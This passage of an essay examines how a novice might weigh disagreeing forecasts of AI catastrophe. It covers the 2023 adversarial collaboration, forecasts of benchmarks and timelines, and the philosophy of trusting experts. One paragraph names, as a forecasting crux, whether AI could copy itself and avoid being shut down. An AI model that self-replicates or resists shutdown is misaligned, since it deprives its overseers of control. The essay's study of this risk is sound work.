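The more worried group did better, counting only the AI questions. Whether that should raise someone's estimate of catastrophe depends on whether the two groups disagree about risk because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

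### Two months of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results, including the blogger Scott Alexander, had suspected that many participants were new to the arguments for AI risk and hadn't had enough time to absorb them. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters who had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI and were mostly safety researchers or generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and could question AI risk experts in three sessions. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, they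 also had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
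|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | almost 0% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants said they had lowered their estimates because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well.

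The median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe fell from 1:3 to 1:4, and the median sceptic's rose by a factor of 1.2. Moving from the sceptics' final median of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. This is equivalent to nearly eight independent signs, each twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

By the Good Judgment Project's measures, the sceptics would look like the better forecasters. Nine of the eleven sceptics changed their estimates, compared with six of the concerned group, and the sceptics' changes were much smaller in percentage points. But those changes were smaller mostly because the sceptics' estimates started low.

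The sceptics' steadiness isn't a sign of dogmatism either, because rational and stubborn sceptics alike would have expected to finish the project about where they started. By the rule that limits how often a low estimate can rise, someone whose estimate is 0.12% should see at most a 0.6% chance of it ever reaching 20%.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 candidates, most of which would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

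Rosenberg and colleagues use two hypothetical forecasters, each of whom gives some event a 20% chance, to illustrate how informative their better questions were. The concerned one starts at a 25% risk of catastrophe and would drop to 6.2% if the event happened or rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The sceptic starts at 1% and would rise to 3.4% if the event happened or drop to 0.4% if it didn't. Even after such an event, a concerned forecaster and a sceptic would usually still give very different estimates of the risk.

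Near-term progress in many AI abilities was not a strong crux. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. That weakens the argument that the experts' better forecasts of benchmark scores make their higher risk estimates more credible.

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics who have been surprised by how fast AI has improved still have some reason to expect this sooner, which would leave more time before 2100 for things to go wrong. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

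Sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which might make them look like hedgehogs.

Readers argued about this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while anyone who expects continuity can just point to history. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. He added that the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting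 a mistake. His point has some merit, but expecting slow change has since led superforecasters to make poor forecasts about AI benchmarks.

The institute's researchers noticed that sceptics met deadlines more reliably and answered more emails, and thought the sceptics might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience, a broad personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination. Neither trait is the same as actively open-minded thinking (AOT). In the Good Judgment Project, people who rated themselves as more conscientious were slightly less accurate. In 2024 the institute still listed the effect of personality on AI forecasts as a topic for future research. No published study seems to have given AI-risk forecasters an AOT questionnaire and then scored their forecasts on AI questions.

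### How estimates have moved since 2022

Superforecasters already had some warning that they were underestimating AI. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from several groups. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. A habit of making small revisions works well when the first estimate is nearly right, but these forecasters needed to make a large one.

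Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

| Measure for the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
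|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

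The forecasters did well on most benchmarks, but their revenue forecasts were far too low. Among those who gave 80% ranges, the ranges were, if anything, slightly too wide on three of the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the true figure. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from "medium" to "high". It did rise, so even people who were unusually worried about AI underestimated that danger.

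Forecasts for one benchmark, FrontierMath, show that a large update can be right. OpenAI's o3 model came out while the survey was open and raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before o3 came out, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, which was a slight overreaction but a smaller error.

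Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .39). As in the 2022 tournament, people with very different long-term views were about equally accurate on near-term questions.

Since 2025 the institute has run regular surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces. One question uses a scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average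 level that the same people expected AI to reach by 2040, when asked nine months apart:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did and have nearly caught up with them. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Both groups' median forecast was an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100. The median date for AGI, if it comes, was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave 9%. The 2022 forecasts are only roughly comparable with the newer ones because the definitions and the people differ.

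The new forecasts may already underestimate AI progress. The panel estimated the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters said 3.5. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. By December the strongest AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although "often" is a looser standard than 80% reliability.

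Years of underestimates suggest that many forecasters were slow to learn from their mistakes about AI, although estimates can rationally drift in one direction for a while. People who expect AI to matter more don't necessarily expect a catastrophe. About 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts on the panel thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be good overall.

### Individual records and AI forecasters

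A few people have audited individual AI forecasters, but in each case someone chose what to audit. Ben Garfinkel's 2022 essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* concentrates on Yudkowsky's mistakes, such as his expectation, at about 20, that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity. Kokotajlo's forecasts get attention partly because a scenario he wrote in 2021 turned out well, so his reputation also reflects selection. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the scenario's own writers judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as they had predicted. They were grading themselves, and accuracy about the pace of progress is little evidence about the catastrophe at the end of one of the scenario's branches. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines,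 2023–2026* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates for general AI later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Even without selection, short records on one connected subject would be weak evidence.

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled humans on ordinary tournament questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance (p = .935). A year earlier the gap was 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Critics question how much skill that benchmark requires, because it shows entrants the current market price on some questions. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants scored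 worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. These results don't show that a novice should trust an AI system's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers still need to learn how the systems' accuracy declines on less conventional questions, and a question about 2100 is much further from their tested range than one about an election or a stock price.

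## The argument from thinking habits to trust on AI catastrophe

Nobody has shown that open-minded people estimate the risk of AI catastrophe more accurately than others, so a novice who relies on thinking habits has to infer it from other evidence. Say she has read both researchers, the one at 2% and the one at 40%, and one of them strikes her as more open-minded. Before she gives that researcher's estimate more weight, four things need to be true:

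1. The habit goes with accuracy. People with more of it must forecast better on average.
2. She can see the habit. Her impression from essays and interviews must match how the researcher really thinks.
3. The link carries over. A habit that goes with accuracy on questions about the next few months must also go with accuracy on an unprecedented event, perhaps decades away, for which nobody has a score.
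4. The two researchers differ in the habit. If both have plenty of it, it can't separate them.

If any of these is false, the argument fails, and if each is only partly true, the losses multiply.

### Why judge the person at all

Philosophers call her predicament the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether someone can justifiably prefer one of two disagreeing experts while remaining a novice. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is always blind. Goldman replies that a novice can lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons of her own for thinking that his are good. He lists five places to look for them:

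- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Thinking habits fit best under arguments, though they aren't on the list themselves. Most of what an expert says in defence of his view is esoteric, meaning that a novice can't check it. But she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and Goldman treats this as a fallible sign that the first has greater expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce those too.

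Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to believe in a danger if it is real, a likelihood ratio of 3. If a colleague has an 80% chance of agreeing with him whether he is right or wrong, her agreement leaves the ratio at 3. If she would agree 60% of the time when he is right and 20% when he is wrong, her agreement raises it to 9. People who came to fear AI through the same few essays are closer to the first case, and so are sceptics who dismissed the risk because their colleagues did.

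Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In the dispute over AI, though, people on either side can have a financial interest, since an AI company's employee may profit from public confidence and a safety researcher's salary may depend on public worry.

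Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about which experts to trust. A novice can't calculate whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can tell whether the astronomers were right. With predictions of AI catastrophe, people may not be able to check who was right until it is too late. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

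Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is much more optimistic. She wants citizens to check whether scientists have relevant expertise, are honest, and respond responsibly to objections, and whether the trustworthy ones agree. She uses global warming as her test case and argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can do this easily.

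Her standard of responsible response is the closest of the four to open-minded thinking. In her example, someone says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists the fossils that lead from a four-legged land mammal to modern whales, and the first speaker repeats his claim. A listener can see that he hasn't answered without knowing any anatomy.

But Anderson also advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus forms. Scientists have reached one on global warming, while informed people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe still differ by a factor of twenty or more. A layperson who suspended judgment still wouldn't know how to vote or whether to change careers.

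Baron's case for AOT as a standard for choosing authorities depends on people noticing signs of it. Baron and High (2019) tested this in *People who endorse actively open-minded thinking (AOT) are sensitive to cues*, with two studies of 100 American adults each. In the first, participants rated pairs of political statements. In one pair, one statement said that Obamacare had devastated many hard-working Americans and that there was no good reason to keep it, and the other first admitted that the law had helped some citizens. People with higher AOT scores favored the qualified versions more strongly when rating trust (a correlation of .36) and fairness (.37).

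The second study compared unjustified certainty with caution, for example a scientist saying that an earthquake "won't happen" rather than that it "is unlikely". People with higher AOT scores again tended to prefer the cautious speaker more strongly, with correlations of .36 for trust and .47 for credibility.

So some novices respond to signs of open-mindedness, at least in short statements written to differ in little else. The study also suggests that the people least inclined to open-minded thinking get the least help from these signs. It didn't test whether the sources novices trusted were more accurate.

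The philosopher Johnny Brennan has a related worry that novices who already hold a wrong opinion need Anderson's criteria most and are the least likely to apply them correctly. In a 2020 paper, he expresses only "reserved" optimism and proposes that novices also examine how reliably they judge experts. Two critics replied, and Brennan wrote on the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective website that they were right to temper his optimism further.

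### Ability, effort and feedback

Open-minded forecasters may do well mainly because they are clever or hard-working. The tournament data fit this fairly well, since actively open-minded thinking (AOT) added little to predictions of accuracy once researchers controlled for intelligence and knowledge. A defender of the argument can answer that a novice only needs a sign of accuracy and doesn't need to know what causes it.

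That answer works only if the people she is comparing differ in ability and effort. Two researchers who have each studied AI full time for a decade probably differ less in these than two random volunteers do. If open-mindedness predicted accuracy only through ability and effort, it would not predict which of two equally able and hardworking people was more accurate.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein raise a different difficulty in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They came from rival schools, one sceptical of expert intuition and one impressed by it, and tried to work out when each was right. They conclude that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities, which takes long practice with quick, clear feedback.

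Kahneman and Klein consider medicine and firefighting fairly predictable, but they say that long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual share prices are made in a "zero-validity environment". Larrick and Feiler say in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people develop expertise only when they get immediate, accurate feedback on a predictable task. Nobody has had such feedback on forecasts of AI catastrophe.

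One reasonable reply is that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas people who estimate the risk of catastrophe mostly reason step by step. Kahneman and Klein also point out that skill can still improve results in an uncertain environment, as it does in poker. Another reply is that the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's long-range study made better 25-year forecasts than the generalists, even though they had little chance to practise them.

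These replies make it plausible that someone could be skilled at forecasting AI catastrophe, but they don't give the novice a reason to think open-mindedness would identify that person. If nothing anyone knows today helps to predict the outcome, no one has a skill that open-mindedness could correlate with. An open-minded person might still avoid claiming too much certainty, but without an agreed base rate it isn't clear whether 2% or 40% is the more overconfident estimate.

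### When both sides look trustworthy

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that criteria like Goldman's fail in the disputes where novices most need them. Disputes that a criterion could easily settle have usually been settled already. In those that persist, both sides have credentials and fluent rebuttals. Climate contrarians, for instance, had the support of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and they answer appeals to consensus by accusing climate scientists of groupthink. To judge that accusation, a novice would have to know the field well enough to say how much climate scientists ought to rely on one another.

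Levy compares this to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field passes judgment on questions in another. He accepts that people use the criteria and can gain knowledge that way. But he thinks the criteria only let people extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, which doesn't help someone who trusts the wrong sources or doesn't know whom to trust.

This objection applies only partly to thinking habits. The evidence linking them to accuracy comes from many thousands of scored forecasts, so the novice doesn't have to decide for herself what good reasoning looks like. She does have to trust forecasting researchers, but Levy allows that kind of trust. His objection applies again when she assumes that their results hold for AI catastrophe, because she doesn't know enough about AI to judge whether that question is sufficiently like the tournament questions.

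Levy's point about persistent disputes also applies to thinking habits. Researchers whom the public still takes seriously after years of argument have probably all learned to acknowledge objections, though they may differ more in their behaviour than in their questionnaire answers.

Experts can also imitate the visible habits. Anyone can begin a paragraph with "I could be wrong", and forecasters in the Good Judgment Project cited more past cases when the organisers rewarded it, but their accuracy improved little. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) offers a behavioural measure that is harder to fake. In this kind of test, someone argues for a position she rejects, and people who hold it judge whether the argument could have come from one of them. The test might expose a researcher who only sounds fair. But it probably wouldn't have separated the sceptics from the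 concerned participants in the 2023 debates on AI risk, because both groups could summarise their opponents' arguments well.

Open-mindedness is also more credible when it risks disapproval. Stafford's *The costs of being open-minded* describes experiments in which people thought less of someone who chose to follow, rather than block, a typical member of the opposing party, whom they saw as immoral. They approved of the same openness when the opponent was less typical of the party. A researcher who concedes a point that her own allies dislike therefore gives better evidence of open-mindedness than one who praises debate in general. The same disapproval may lead some experts to hide their open-mindedness.

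### Favouring people who agree

A novice who already leans towards one side may see open-mindedness mainly in the people on that side. Baron and High found some evidence against this. Participants who agreed more with statements they attributed to Democrats had higher AOT scores, but they were not noticeably more responsive to the qualifiers (correlations of .10 for fairness and .03 for trust). With only 100 participants, this result doesn't rule out a modest link, nor does it show that participants judged friends and opponents by the same standard.

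Brennan's advice to examine oneself could help here. Before reading either researcher, the novice could list what makes a response to an objection fair, then apply the same list to both. She could also ask a friend with the opposite leaning to apply it. If they disagree about who is more open-minded, her impression probably reflects which researcher she agrees with.

### How much of the signal survives

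The losses are easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *a* be the correlation between the novice's impression and the expert's real habit, and *b* the correlation between the habit and accuracy. If we measure everything in standard deviations, then

impression = *a* × habit + noise

accuracy = *b* × habit + other causes

If the noise is unrelated to the other causes, the habit is the only link between impression and accuracy, so their correlation is *a* × *b*.

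For AOT, *b* was about .13 in the tournament after correcting for measurement noise. Nobody has measured how well readers' impressions match the open-mindedness of public experts, so the correlation of .4 used here is a guess. With that guess, the novice's impression would correlate with accuracy at .4 × .13, or about .05. By the formula used throughout, she would pick the better of two experts 52% of the time. With a stronger marker that has a *b* of .5, the correlation would be .20 and she would be right 56% of the time.

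Both calculations assume that the habit predicts accuracy on AI catastrophe as well as it did in the tournament. If only part of the link carries over, *b* shrinks in proportion:

| Link between habit and accuracy in tournaments | All of it carries over | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| .13 | .05 (52%) | .03 (51%) | .01 (50%) |
| .50 | .20 (56%) | .10 (53%) | .05 (52%) |

Assuming that half the link is lost isn't very pessimistic, because among Tetlock's political experts, skill on short-range questions seemed to carry over only partly to long-range ones.

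Similarity between experts weakens the argument even more, because it affects both links. If the public experts vary half as much in the habit as the tournament forecasters did, the .20 for the stronger marker falls to about .06, even if the link carries over fully.

The simple chain may understate how well a reader's impression predicts accuracy, because the impression can also reflect knowledge and diligence, which are linked to accuracy too. That probably helps to explain why readers' ratings in the tournament predicted accuracy over a season much better than the chain would suggest. On single forecasts, however, the ratings did about as poorly as the chain implies. A novice with a log of an expert's revisions on dozens of questions could use the full .5 without relying on an impression, but hardly any public expert keeps such a log.

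Suppose the novice uses these percentages to weight the two researchers' estimates, which is crude. Weighting 2% and 40% equally gives an average of 21%. Giving the sceptic 52% of the weight lowers it to 20%, and giving the sceptic 56% lowers it to 19%. Her method of averaging matters far more. If she takes the geometric mean of the researchers' odds instead of averaging their probabilities, she gets about 10%.

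### Four uses for the habits

The argument is weakest when used to rank individual experts. That use requires all four claims to hold fairly strongly, and even in the favourable case the novice is wrong 44% of the time. She shouldn't choose between two serious researchers' estimates by which researcher seems more open-minded.

Screening out the worst sources requires much less. The novice only has to recognise when the habit is glaringly absent, and that absence has to indicate poor judgment. Work on written rationales supports this, since text scores mostly separated careless forecasters from the rest. Human readers also have some ability to do this. Karvetski and colleagues found that the features readers rewarded tended to be the ones associated with accurate forecasts (a correlation of .45 across features).

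Skipper proposes in *The Humility Heuristic* that people worth trusting admit what they don't know. Taken literally, this rule gives a novice a reason to distrust someone who never admits ignorance, but not a reason to trust everyone who does, because unreliable people can admit ignorance too.

She should keep the screen loose. Suppose her impression of experts correlates with their accuracy at .20 and she drops the fifth who impress her least. Under the bell-curve assumption, about 39% of those she drops would be more accurate than average, and the remaining experts would be only 0.07 standard deviations more accurate, on average, than the original group. Screening works better than this if the differences in accuracy are largest at the bottom, as with the rationales. But researchers who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 2% and at 40% can both pass.

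Weighting a group average also has some support, since giving more weight to people with favourable traits improved the crowd's forecasts in IARPA's later tournament. For AI catastrophe, though, the weights would probably change little. If 50 experts say 2% and 50 say 40%, the unweighted average is 21%. If the novice gives double weight to anyone who seems open-minded, and that is 60% of the first group and 50% of the second, the average falls to 20.4%. It would move further only if open-mindedness were much more common on one side, and then she would have to ask whether she was just rewarding people for agreeing with her.

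Performance, where people can observe it, is a better basis for deciding how much weight to give each person's judgment. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte used a large set of real human probability judgments to simulate communities whose members gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them. The communities learned to defer to better performers, and learned faster when members shared information about reputations. Forecasters could do this with near-term questions about AI, but not with catastrophe itself.

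Finally, the novice can use these habits to guide her own thinking. She then doesn't have to detect a habit in strangers, and it doesn't matter whether the experts differ. But the habit has to cause better judgment, which wasn't necessary when she was using it to choose between experts. Small updates don't meet this requirement, because artificially shrinking forecasters' updates made their forecasts worse. Looking for contrary evidence and starting from past cases are better candidates. People who looked for such evidence more often in the laboratory task did better, and randomly assigned training that included base rates improved tournament forecasts.

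This use fits Baron's original idea of AOT as a standard for thinking, and Brennan's advice that novices assess themselves, but it has limits when most of the arguments are esoteric. If the novice changes her estimate every time she meets an argument she can't answer, she will end up agreeing with whoever makes the most arguments. It may be fair for her to note an argument she can't evaluate, find out how the other side responds, and leave her estimate roughly where it was.
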